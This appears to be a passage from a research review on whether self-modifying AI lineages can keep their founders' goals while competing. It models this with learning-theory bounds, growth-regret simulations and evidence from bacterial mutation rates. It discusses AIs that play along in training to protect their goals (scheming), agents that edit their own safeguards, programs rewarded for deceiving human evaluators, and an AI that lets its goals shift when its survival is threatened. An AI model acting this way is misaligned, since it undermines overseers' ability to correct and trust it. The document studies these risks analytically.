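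The danger comes from too much flexibility. Suppose an agent sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labelling of ten points, even a random one, so a perfect score on ten examples is no evidence that the agent will get the eleventh right. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can fit under every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. An agent that raises the degree whenever its score improves can keep adding flexibility faster than it gathers data.

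Wang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of learning from any source of data survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together. It isn't enough for each version to have a finite capacity, since the capacities might keep growing.

They also propose a two-gate rule that keeps an agent within such a limit. The agent accepts a change only if

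error of new version on held-out data ≤ error of old version − (2ε + τ)

and the new version's rules belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The measured error may be too high by ε for the old version and too low by ε for the new one, so subtracting 2ε leaves a real improvement of at least τ.

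If ε is two percentage points and τ is one, a change has to cut the measured error by five points, so a real improvement of two points would usually be rejected. The agent also rejects every improvement that needs more capacity than K allows. Raising K increases the required cut in measured error, because ε grows roughly as √(K/n), where n is the number of held-out examples. Keeping ε the same with four times the capacity takes about four times as many examples. Every accepted change removes at least one point of true error, so if an agent starts at 30% error and the best rule within the limit has 10%, it can make at most twenty changes.

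The rule protects only the agent's ability to learn, so it would allow a change that replaced the agent's goals entirely, as long as prediction improved. But it does suggest that an agent may need restraint just to remain a good learner, in which case a rival that accepts every apparent improvement could be worse off than one that checks each change. It is hard to tell how much worse, because the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for any source of data, and large neural networks often generalise well without them. The proof that an agent will destroy its own guarantee also assumes that its utility rewards extra capacity for its own sake.

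*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if self-modification adds capacity without limit, a finite amount of corrective feedback may no longer generalise. The paper is about people correcting an AI, but an agent trying to retrain a successor whose goals had drifted would have the same difficulty.

The two gates protect nothing if the agent can edit them. Wang and colleagues note that an agent may have reason to weaken the gates, and that any mechanism protecting them would itself need protection. They don't claim to have solved this problem. An agent that relies on a separate evaluator to keep its goals has the same problem, particularly if it can edit its own procedure for self-modification.

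### Stability or slow change

Goertzel proposes giving an AI a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change, instead of fixing a goal in place. He distinguishes goal stability, in which the main goals settle and then stay much the same, from moderated goal evolution, in which they may keep changing, but only at a modest pace.

His main tool for goal stability is the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be the process that turns one version of the agent into the next, and d a measure of the distance between versions. If there is a number c below 1 such that

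d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for any two versions x and y, then repeated self-modification converges on a single version that F leaves unchanged. Each change is at most c times as large as the one before. If the first moves the agent by one unit and c is 0.5, the total movement can never exceed 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two units. If c is 0.9, the limit is ten. (Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over the agent's states, but the reasoning is the same.)

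The theorem guarantees that the agent will settle, but not that it will settle where it began. An agent that cares about its present goals would also want the total movement to be small. Moderated evolution gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits the size of each step but not the total. A goal that moves by at most 0.01 units per generation can move a whole unit in a hundred generations.

Goertzel also suggests a hybrid, in which an AI lets its goals evolve when it understands the situation well, keeps them fixed when too much is uncertain, and allows faster change in special circumstances, such as when its survival is at stake. Such an agent could give up some goal stability when a competitor threatened it and otherwise keep its goals nearly constant. He describes his mathematics as semi-formal, with proofs only roughly sketched, so the metagoals are better read as a proposal than a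 proven method.

### How much change would an agent accept?

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an AI's goals would stop changing once it began doing whatever training rewards in order to protect them. The view that they would, which he calls the crystallization hypothesis, is that the goals already lead to the rewarded behaviour, so only the AI's skills have room to improve. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain after every brick to make him better at stacking. The altruist would probably come out loving well-stacked bricks. His habits of attention and his tastes are part of both his skill and his values, so the machine can hardly change one without changing the other.

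Carlsmith raises another problem, which he credits to Katja Grace. If an AI behaves well in training because it wants to make paperclips later, an AI that wants to make staples later would behave just as well. The reward then doesn't favor paperclips over staples, so the AI's goal might drift.

But goal protection can be partial. On a looser version of the hypothesis, the AI's goals change somewhat, but it still wants its future self to have power. Carlsmith's example is a paperclip-maker that training turns into a maker of blue paperclips. The new version has to spend some resources on paint, but it still makes paperclips. He finds it fairly plausible that agents whose goals often shift a little would do badly if they couldn't tolerate these shifts, at least where training rewards immediate results. An agent with no such tolerance might decline to improve itself, as the legal scholar Peter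 Salib has argued AIs may do.

A little arithmetic shows how much change would be worth accepting. Let s be the value that the present agent places on a unit of resources in its successor's hands, compared with a unit in its own. It gains from building the successor if

s × (successor's resources) > resources it would have without the change

If paint takes 10% of the resources, s is 0.9, and the successor needs at least 11% more resources to make the change worthwhile. If s is 0.5, it needs twice as many. If s is 0, as for the altruist who ends up caring only about bricks, no amount is enough.

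A looser standard also leaves more room to learn. Suppose a single weight θ affects both a goal, with loss ½θ², and a skill, with loss ½(θ − 1)². An agent that keeps θ at 0 learns nothing of the skill. If it lets θ move to 0.1, the loss on the skill falls from 0.5 to 0.405, while the loss on the goal rises by only 0.005. The gain is nineteen times the harm, because a small step away from the best setting for the goal barely increases the goal's loss. At θ = 0.5, the gain is only three times the harm. But real goals may not degrade this smoothly. The simulated customer-service agent that began handing out refunds after a single high rating changed its behaviour abruptly.

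Checking also takes less work. An agent that only has to detect changes affecting one situation in 100 needs about a hundredth as many random tests as one that has to detect changes affecting one in 10,000. For a diffuse goal, where testing may be the larger burden, this reduction could matter more than any gain in learning.

But small concessions might add up to something the founder would have refused, even if each one looks worthwhile to the agent that makes it. If each generation values its successor's resources at 90% of its own, and the losses multiply, the founder would value the tenth generation's resources at only about 35% of its own. The founder could reduce this risk by having each generation compare its successor with the founder's original goals instead of its own, provided later generations still care to make the comparison.

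## When does slower learning become lower fitness?

The experiments on protection measure test scores, training hours and extra computation, but protection reduces fitness only to the extent that it slows a lineage's growth. A rival that doesn't protect its goals also loses growth, because some of its unchecked changes will do harm. Protection therefore puts a lineage at a disadvantage only if it slows growth more than those harmful changes slow the rival's.

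### The break-even condition

Because growth compounds, it is convenient to measure it in logarithms. A lineage that doubles in a generation has a log growth of ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose two lineages would both have log growth r per generation if they lost nothing. One preserves its goals and loses c per generation to protection. The other lets its goals drift and loses d per generation to harmful changes. After t generations,

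size of preserving lineage / size of drifting lineage = starting ratio × e^((d − c)t)

So preserving goals gives higher fitness when c is less than d. The table shows how the effect of a constant gap between c and d builds up when the lineages start at equal size.

| Gap per generation | Slower lineage's share after 50 generations | Generations until the ratio is 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48.8% | 4,605 |
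| 0.01 | 37.8% | 461 |
| 0.05 | 7.6% | 92 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 46 |

Only harm to growth counts towards d. If the book-lover's successors become book-burners and multiply just as fast, d is zero, even if the founder would have hated the result. If 3% of a lineage's successors don't work at all, d is −ln(0.97), or about 0.03. A lineage that doesn't care about its goals may still test whether its successors work, which would keep d small, though performance tests would miss some damage. The self-modified assistants that Das and colleagues studied completed more tasks but also failed more safety tests. Those failures would add to d only if they led someone to shut the agents down or cut off their resources.

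The size of c depends on how much of each generation is spent learning. Safety-preserving fine-tuning, for example, adds about 16% to the computation of a training run. If a lineage doubles every generation and spends the whole generation training, the same growth takes 1.16 times as long, so its log growth over the original period falls from 0.693 to 0.598. That makes c about 0.096, enough for a rival with no losses to outnumber it 100 to 1 in 48 generations. If training takes up only a tenth of the generation and the rest is spent acquiring hardware, c is about 0.011. If the lineage can train successors while it waits for hardware, c may be zero.

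### Growth regret

A lineage can also learn too little rather than too slowly, and keep acting in ways that no longer suit its surroundings. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a simple model to calculate how much growth the lineage loses as a result. Each copy of an AI chooses between two actions, taking the first with probability f. The environment then rewards the same action for every copy. Copies that chose it leave m offspring each, and the others leave none.

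If the environment rewards the first action with probability p, the lineage's average log growth is

log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage whose copies all take the more promising action dies out the first time the environment rewards the other one, so it does better to divide its copies in proportion to the odds. Growth regret is the growth that a lineage loses by choosing any other f:

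regret = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the KL divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. It measures how far the lineage remains from the best behaviour, whereas the fine-tuning experiments used KL divergence to measure how far a model had moved from its old behaviour.

If p is 0.7 and a lineage keeps f at 0.5, its regret is 0.7 ln(1.4) + 0.3 ln(0.6), or about 0.082. At that average rate, a rival with f at 0.7 would outnumber it 100 to 1 after about 56 generations from equal shares. The actual ratio depends on luck, because the rival's size relative to the fixed lineage is multiplied by 1.4 whenever the environment rewards the first action and by 0.6 whenever it rewards the second. After 56 generations, the fixed lineage still has about a one in twenty chance of being ahead.

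Small errors cause very little regret, because regret grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best behaviour. A lineage with f at 0.68 instead of 0.7 has a regret of about 0.0009, so its rival would need about 5,000 generations to outnumber it 100 to 1.

The loss of 0.082 comes from fixed behaviour, and an agent can change its behaviour while keeping its goals fixed. An agent that wants paperclips can notice that the first action now succeeds 70% of the time and change f to 0.7, because more copies of itself will mean more paperclips. An agent that wants staples has the same reason to change. A fixed goal leads to this loss only if it prevents the agent from adapting, for instance because the agent objects to the first action in itself or protects its goal so crudely that it also freezes its behaviour.

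### Adapting by selection, learning or search

Lo and Zhao use growth regret to compare three ways a population can adapt after the environment changes. At the start, a small share of the population already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still behaves in the old one.

- In *Darwinian* evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The population adapts only as the better-suited lineage outgrows the other.
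- In *Lamarckian* evolution, copies also learn and pass on what they have learned. Each generation of the unsuited lineage closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best.
- In *agent-directed* evolution, the unsuited lineage also generates n variants of itself in each generation. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a fraction ρ. An external evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

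Lo and Zhao ran 200,000 simulations in which the best behaviour moved from 0.4 to 0.6. One copy in 10,000 was suited to the change from the start, with λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5. The table gives the average number of generations the population took to cut its regret to a given share of the initial level.

| Regret remaining | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
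|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian adaptation is slow here mainly because the suited lineage starts out so rare. In the long run, regret shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2Δ under Darwinian evolution, where Δ is the suited lineage's initial growth advantage. Under Lamarckian evolution the rate is −2 ln(1 − λ), and search always adds to it. Lamarckian evolution therefore beats Darwinian evolution in the long run if

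λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

In the simulations, Δ is about 0.081, so learning has to close at least 7.8% of the gap per generation. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population took 223 generations to reduce its regret to 1%, longer than the Darwinian population took. Slow learners still improve enough to keep the suited lineage from replacing them quickly.

A lineage's chance of keeping its goals depends greatly on how the population adapts. In Darwinian adaptation, better-suited lineages replace unsuited ones, whose goals dwindle with them. Learning lets an unsuited lineage survive by changing its behaviour, and the model does not require its goals to change too.

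In the model, a lineage whose protection only slows its learning falls behind by a limited factor. Suppose two lineages both have f at 0.5 when the best behaviour becomes 0.7. One closes 10% of the gap per generation, while the other, slowed by protection, closes 5%. Total regret over all later generations is about 0.45 for the first and 0.87 for the second. The faster learner therefore ends up about 1.5 times as large (e^0.42), and the ratio levels off there because the two lineages come to behave the same way. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that a lineage that keeps closing a fixed share of the gap never falls behind an already suited rival by more than a fixed factor.

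Slower learning therefore drives a lineage towards a zero share only if the environment keeps changing. If a change comparable to the first arrives every 50 generations, the slower learner loses roughly 0.0085 per generation on average, and this loss compounds. If protection leaves a permanent gap in behaviour, the loss compounds even without further change. The distinction between learning a task late and never learning it fully, which came up with gradient projection, thus matters even more for fitness than for test scores.

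A slow learner can also catch up by searching more. With ρ at 0.5, a lineage that closes 10% of the gap through learning and tries one variant per generation reduces its regret at a long-run rate of 0.82. A lineage that closes only 5% but tries two variants reduces its regret at a rate of 0.94. In this case, a lineage that learns more slowly because it protects its goals can make up the difference with one more variant per generation, though its rival could also try more. When ρ is below 1, each additional variant helps less than the one before, and the total benefit has a ceiling.

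### Improving towards the wrong target

All of this assumes that the evaluator can identify which variant is best for growth. Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The lineage approaches that target as fast as it would approach the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving, but its true regret settles above zero. Trying more variants only makes the lineage reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

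If the best behaviour is 0.7 and the evaluator's target is 0.6, the lineage eventually loses about 0.022 per generation. From then on, a well-suited rival needs about 213 generations to go from equal size to 100 times as large. The population recovers only because the model includes a lineage that already behaves optimally and gradually takes over. This takeover is slower when the wrong target is closer to the right one.

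Selecting successors by the wrong target can slow the growth of either lineage. A drifting lineage that uses a flawed benchmark will move steadily towards whatever scores well on it, and the resulting loss belongs in d. A goal-preserving lineage also has the wrong target for growth, because it selects successors by how well they serve its founder's goals. If its evaluator ranks successors that make many paperclips above those that make many copies, the lineage will lose growth even if the evaluator works exactly as the founder intended. A founder could reduce this loss by scoring successors on how many paperclips their lineage will eventually make, since that depends partly on how fast the lineage multiplies.

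### Harris's theory of self-designing AIs

Lo and Zhao describe behaviour with a single number, whereas *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) allows a successor to differ from its parent in any way. Each program in the model has some probability of proposing each possible successor, and the possible designs form an infinite tree that never returns to an earlier program. Humans decide how many of the proposed successors run, and a program's fitness is the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants.

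Harris begins with the Price equation, a standard result in biology. Let z be any measurable trait, f a program's fitness and f̄ the average fitness. From one generation to the next,

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

where z′ is the average trait among a parent's offspring. The first term is selection: if programs with more of the trait are fitter, the trait becomes more common. The second is the change between parents and offspring, averaged over parents in proportion to their success.

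The equation shows two ways a population can lose a goal. Let z be 1 for a program with the founder's goal and 0 for any other, so that average z is the share of programs with the goal. Suppose half the programs have the goal, their fitness is 0.9 against 1.0 for the rest, and 2% of their offspring fail to inherit it. Selection lowers the share by 2.6 percentage points and faulty inheritance by another 0.9, leaving 46.4%. If both groups were equally fit, faulty inheritance alone would still lower the share by one percentage point, so a goal can disappear even if it doesn't reduce fitness.

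When z is fitness itself and offspring exactly match their parents, the second term is zero. Average fitness then rises by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, which is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Self-designing AIs may change so much in a generation that the second term dominates, and it can be negative. In biology, a negative second term can let a less fit type outcompete a fitter one if the less fit type's offspring tolerate mutation better, which is called survival of the flattest. Harris's simplest example is a chain of programs, each of which designs one slightly worse successor. Average fitness falls forever because there is never a better program to select.

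#### Lineage exponents

Harris uses the lineage exponent to predict which lineage will outgrow the others in the long run. If a program has Z(s) descendants after s generations, its exponent is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows. This equals the long-run geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness. For a lineage with steady log growth r − c, the exponent is e^(r − c).

Because the mean is geometric, bad generations lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. A reckless lineage might alternate between an average fitness of 2, when a redesign succeeds, and 0.6, when one goes wrong. The ordinary average is 1.3, but the geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.6, or about 1.095. Starting from equal numbers, a cautious lineage with a steady fitness of 1.12 would outnumber it 100 to 1 after about 208 generations. Measuring d for a lineage that takes large risks therefore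 requires the geometric mean of its fitness across good and bad generations.

The takeover criterion applies to any division of programs into two groups, such as those with a certain goal and those without it. If the first group's exponent is higher than the second's, the first group's share of the population approaches 100%. When growth rates never settle down, the first group's lowest long-run rate has to exceed the second's highest. The losing group need not shrink. By the time the cautious lineage is 100 times as large as the reckless one, the reckless one has grown more than a hundred-million-fold, provided there are enough resources for both. Its goals have lost influence relative to the cautious lineage's, but they can still have enormous effects.

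A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their success counts as its own. An unimpressive program may therefore have a high exponent because one of its distant descendants will be excellent. A goal-preserving lineage that is less fit now could still win if it reaches better designs later, since the lineage that is currently fitter may run out of improvements.

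#### Locked copies

Harris adds the condition that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only ever produces copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable level and that almost every program's fitness ends up close to it.

A program's locked copies form a line that keeps the program's fitness, even if it also designs many worse successors. When a better program appears, it produces a locked line too, and that line outgrows the earlier ones. Even a small η is enough, because a line that starts as 1% of a program's offspring can still grow exponentially. A weaker condition, that every program has some chance of producing an offspring at least as fit as itself, does not ensure convergence. Later generations can still lose the fitness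 that an earlier one preserved, so the population's average fitness may keep fluctuating.

In the limit, almost the whole population consists of locked copies, each of which preserves an entire design. A locked copy's goals and skills stay fixed, and it never learns anything that changes its fitness. Lineages that keep redesigning themselves discover the better programs, and perfect copying has the advantage only once there is little left to discover. The goals that survive are those of the fittest designs, whatever those goals are. If no design with the founder's goal can come close to the maximum fitness, that goal's share of the population falls to zero, even though some copies preserve it perfectly.

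The result also depends on fitness having a limit. Without one, programs so much fitter than their predecessors can keep appearing that every older locked line becomes insignificant. A large share of the population can then have very low fitness at any time, because the newest and fittest program also produces many unfit ones.

Human control of fitness also matters. Harris considers a case in which capability and the ability to deceive human evaluators both win a program more resources. If the two contribute separately and programs can inherit them independently, locking and a limit on fitness drive both to their maximum. He suggests that allocating resources by objective tests could remove this reward for deception. His theorems hold for any fixed way of assigning fitness, but the model leaves out communication and strategic interaction between AIs. It also assumes that programs don't change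 how they design successors in response to rivals, so it doesn't cover a goal-preserving AI that speeds up only when a competitor appears.

### Protecting a goal and pursuing it

A paperclip-making AI uses iron, electricity and computing time to make paperclips. If it devotes 5% of its resources to them each generation, and its growth factor is proportional to the rest, its log growth falls by −ln(0.95), or about 0.051, per generation. This loss comes from pursuing the goal, and it can easily be larger than the loss from protecting the goal. A lineage that gave up paperclips and cared only about expansion could use that 5% to grow.

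The distinction matters because a drifting lineage also has goals, and it may spend resources on them. Let k be the loss from pursuing the founder's goal and k′ the loss from pursuing whatever goals the drifting lineage now has. The preserving lineage wins when

c + k < d + k′

If pursuing their goals happens to take the same share of resources in both lineages, k and k′ cancel out and the original condition returns. Over time, however, selection among drifting lineages favours those with a low k′, while a preserving lineage keeps its founder's k. This effect doesn't depend on protection slowing learning, so an AI that could protect its goals without learning more slowly would still fall behind if pursuing them took enough resources.

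Patience can reduce k. An AI that only cares how many paperclips there are in the end can put all its resources into growth during the contest and make paperclips afterwards, but an AI that wants something done in every generation can't wait. Pursuing a goal can also help a lineage grow. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), for example, AIs that help humans give up some immediate reproduction but can gain in the long run if humans restore them first after a shared failure.

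Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, examine a related conflict between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. They use the same model as the one behind growth regret, except that the lineage faces many kinds of situation. In each, a copy either completes the task or obeys the rule, and humans then reward one of the two across the whole lineage. If humans reward the task in 80% of generations, a copy that always completes it has the best individual odds. But a lineage of only such copies dies out the first time humans reward conduct, after five generations on average. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% obey the rule, even though each copy succeeds only 68% of the time.

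Harmful drift can occur in a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. Selection there favours copies that always complete the task, and a lineage that adapts to these conditions appears to be thriving. If it then moves to an environment where humans sometimes reward conduct, it dies out. A rival that had preserved some regard for conduct would have grown more slowly in the test environment but survived the move. The value of d can therefore stay at zero for many generations and then suddenly become very large.

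An absolute goal can be just as dangerous. If a lineage's goal forbids an action it needs to survive in one generation out of a hundred, the lineage lasts a hundred generations on average, however well it learns everything else. Both results depend on the harsh assumptions that copies which choose wrongly leave no offspring and that all copies face the same outcome. When outcomes are independent for each copy, a lineage does best if every copy takes the action with the better odds. When the outcome is the same for all copies only half the time, the best share for the task in the 80% example is 88%.

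Brennan and colleagues also compare a lineage with fixed priorities to one that learns. The fixed lineage gives the task and the rule set weights and decides by comparing what is at stake for each. The learner counts how often humans reward the task in each kind of situation and acts accordingly. In a simulation with 144 kinds of situation, humans never rewarded the task in 60 of them and made tradeoffs in the rest. Even with the best possible weights, the fixed lineage lost 0.074 per generation. A large enough benefit from the task always outweighed the rule, even in the 60 kinds of situation where humans never rewarded the task. The learner's loss fell to 0.005 after 20,000 generations.

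The whole 0.074 loss in this model comes from acting on the weights and none of it from protecting them, so it belongs in k rather than c. The loss would also disappear if an agent with fixed goals treated the weights as a means of gaining resources and revised them as it learned.

However, the learner took about 1,260 generations to start losing less per generation than the fixed lineage, and its earlier losses would have been disastrous in a direct contest. After n encounters with a situation where humans never reward the task, a learner with no initial leaning has lost a total of ln(n + 1). By generation 1,260 it has met each of the 60 such situations about nine times, so it has lost more than 130 in those situations alone. The fixed lineage has lost only about 93 across all 144 situations. If the two lineages had started at equal sizes, the fixed one would on average be more than a trillion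 times as large by then. The fixed lineage has an unfair advantage because its weights were chosen with full knowledge of the environment, but a founder with good initial judgement would have some of the same advantage over a rival that had to learn everything by trial and error.

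## What does biological evolution show about faithful copying?

Competing lineages of organisms copy themselves with differing accuracy, so biology offers some evidence on whether suppressing variation is a losing strategy. A lineage with a low rate of mutation, or inherited genetic change, keeps more of its existing traits but produces fewer variants that might be improvements.

### Why mutation rates are usually low

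Most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, because there are many more ways to damage a working organism than to improve it. A lineage with a high mutation rate therefore produces more defective offspring, and selection usually favours lower rates. *Adapting the engine to the fuel* notes that all organisms limit mutation by proofreading and repair, and describes a large increase in the mutation rate as a high-risk strategy for bacteria.

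Yet no organism copies itself perfectly. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, give two possible reasons. Accurate copying and repair may burden the organism, or the mutation rate may have reached the drift barrier, the point at which lowering it further brings too small an advantage for selection to act on. Neither explanation involves a lineage's need for variation.

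The advantage of copying more faithfully can be very small. *Changing Mutation Rates*, published by the team that runs the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE) on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, estimates that a hundredfold rise in the mutation rate lowers fitness by about 1%. If the effect is proportional, the normal rate lowers fitness by about 0.01%, and halving that rate would gain only 0.005%, or one part in 20,000. In a population much smaller than 20,000, chance differences in who reproduces outweigh an advantage of that size. That organisms still mutate is therefore weak evidence that perfect copiers would lose.

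Extra accuracy can still be a disadvantage. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* examines *E. coli* that lack a gene called *nudJ* and mutate less than normal. It uses resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin as its test and finds that a lower mutation rate and a change in the kinds of mutation can together reduce the bacteria's potential to evolve.

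### The hypermutators in Lenski's experiment

Richard Lenski's long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) is the best-known case of bacteria with high mutation rates outcompeting those with lower rates. It began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Each day, researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh medium, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations. By generation 50,000, six of the twelve populations had become hypermutators, with mutation rates roughly 100 times the original. Mutations had disabled genes that repair DNA or break down molecules that damage it.

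Even at that rate, most offspring carry no new mutation. The original strain produces about 0.0005 point mutations (changes to a single letter of DNA) per genome per generation, so a hypermutator produces about 0.05, or one for every twenty offspring. Only some of these mutations do harm, so the loss is only about 1%. In the break-even condition for competing lineages, *d* is then about 0.01. That is enough for faithful copiers to outnumber hypermutators 100 to 1 in about 460 generations if nothing else changes, and most new hypermutators do die out.

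But new hypermutators keep appearing, because damage to any of a dozen or so large genes can produce one. The LTEE account uses 0.05% as a typical share of hypermutators in a normal population. Each is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next major improvement, so about 5% of these improvements arise in hypermutators. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so descendants that inherit the improvement also inherit the faulty repair gene, and the two spread together, which biologists call hitchhiking. After 14 major improvements, the chance that at least one came from a hypermutator is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. Once hypermutators make up half the population, the odds are 100 to 1 that the next improvement will come from one of them.

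Hypermutators seem to have gained a lasting fitness advantage. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. The three hypermutators among them were the fittest each time. At any one of those points, chance alone would produce that ranking once in 84 tries. The standard deviation in fitness between populations was about 5%. If two populations that far apart competed directly, the fitter would outnumber the other 100 to 1 in roughly 130 generations.

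All nine populations were still improving, however, so a low mutation rate had not stopped the six that had not become hypermutators from adapting. The tests also left out the other three hypermutator populations. One had evolved to feed on citrate in the medium, which makes the standard test unsuitable, and two no longer formed colonies that researchers could count reliably.

Some of the high mutation rates later fell. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population* (Wielgoss et al., 2013) describes a population in which one mutation had raised the rate about 150-fold. Two later lineages independently reduced it by 40–60% and spread. As the population adapted, fewer large improvements remained, so avoiding harmful mutations became relatively more valuable. A partial reduction was a good compromise, because halving a rate 100 times that of the original strain avoids half the harm, while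 beneficial mutations still arise 50 times as fast as in the original strain.

Maddamsetti and Grant (2020) found in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* that mutation rates later fell clearly in three of the six hypermutator populations. In one, the rate returned to roughly its original level when a repeated stretch of DNA in a repair gene went back to its original length. They also describe how large numbers of nearly neutral mutations spread alongside a few beneficial ones in hypermutator populations. Fast-mutating lineages therefore change quickly in ways that have little to do with their success.

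### Short contests, long contests and emergencies

Hypermutators in the LTEE spread only after producing a major improvement, so they are a biased sample. Sprouffske and colleagues avoided this bias by engineering four strains with different mutation rates and letting eight populations of each evolve for 3,000 generations. The table shows the average gain in maximum growth rate over each strain's ancestor.

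| Mutation rate | Gain after 1,000 generations | Gain after 3,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (0.00034 per genome) | −0.01 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.07 | 1.0 |
| Third | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Highest (0.036 per genome) | 0.57 | 0.6 |

The fastest mutators were well ahead after 1,000 generations but had gained the least by the end. Most of their populations that finished with low fitness had gained fitness and then lost it. The final gains have standard errors of about 0.2, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The third strain also began with the lowest fitness, which may have left it more room to improve. The fastest mutators evolved much lower mutation rates during the experiment.

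The LTEE hypermutators did well for tens of thousands of generations at a rate close to that highest one. Population size may explain part of the difference. Sprouffske and colleagues diluted their cultures 100,000-fold each day, compared with 100-fold in the LTEE, and selection removes harmful mutations less effectively from small populations.

Faithful copying is most dangerous when survival requires a change that the lineage hasn't yet made. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* describes 20 lines of *E. coli* that researchers exposed to gradually rising levels of ethanol for about two years. Eight lines came to tolerate 7% ethanol or more, while the other twelve repeatedly died out and never tolerated more than 6%. The paper attributes the difference to hypermutation. By contrast, *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary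 rescue* predicts that strong mutators will remain very rare in a constant environment and that selection will remove any excess.

In *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020) found that *E. coli* lineages with normal mutation rates coexisted in the guts of mice for more than 1,000 generations with lineages whose rates were up to 1,000 times higher. The genetic pattern suggested that a typical harmful mutation lowered fitness by no more than 0.01% per generation.

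### Survival of the flattest

A high mutation rate can also favor robust types over fragile ones that replicate faster, an effect called survival of the flattest. Caltech's announcement of a 2001 experiment by Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and others likened the fast type to a group on a high, narrow peak, where mutation easily knocks offspring off, and the robust type to a group on a lower, broader peak.

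The experiment used digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. From each of 40 ancestors, the researchers started two populations and gave one four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower replicator won once the rate was high enough. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examined the experiment, explains that adapting to a high mutation rate had made the slower programs very robust.

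A robust program can outgrow one that replicates faster only if the mutation rate is high enough. A program's lineage grows in proportion to w × e^(−Uh), where w is its replication rate, U is the average number of mutations per copy and h is the share of mutations that ruin the copy. If a fast program has a w of 1.5 and an h of 0.9, and a robust one has a w of 1 and an h of 0.5, the robust program's lineage grows faster only when U is above ln(1.5)/0.4, or about one mutation per copy. At the 0.05 mutations per copy of an LTEE hypermutator, robustness gives it an advantage of only about 2%, far too little to make up for its slower replication.

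Experiments on viroids, tiny RNA agents that infect plants, gave the same result. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes two viroid species competing in the same host plants. One reproduced quickly but tolerated mutations poorly, and the other reproduced slowly but tolerated them well. The fast species did better under ordinary conditions, but the slow one did better when researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. A second experiment, with an RNA virus and two different mutagens, had very similar results.

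Robust populations don't always win, even when copying is inaccurate. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in all but one pairing. In that pairing, the steep-peak population was close to the mutation rate at which it would have broken down anyway.

Lineages under heavy mutation can also evolve more accurate copying. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* reports that poliovirus did this when researchers treated it with ribavirin, a drug that causes mutations.

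### The error threshold

The error threshold is the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain a particular genetic sequence. In the simplest model, a sequence of L letters reproduces σ times as fast as its mutants, and each letter has a probability u of being miscopied. The sequence persists if

σ × (1 − u)^L > 1

so that its advantage more than makes up for the faulty copies. If σ is 2 and L is 10,000, the highest tolerable error rate is about one in 14,400 letters. A sequence twice as long needs copying about twice as accurate. *Pioneering role of RNA in the early evolution of life* suggests that small genomes, mostly between 2,000 and 25,000 letters, help RNA viruses stay within this limit despite their inaccurate copying.

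*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) shows in a simplified model that the original sequence's net advantage over its mutants falls to zero at the error threshold. The exact threshold depends on the model. For a goal that makes no difference to reproduction, σ is 1 and any error rate above zero is too high to preserve it. This fits the Price equation's result that faulty inheritance alone can remove a goal. To keep such a goal, the lineage has to copy it exactly or find and correct the errors.

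### Conserved cores

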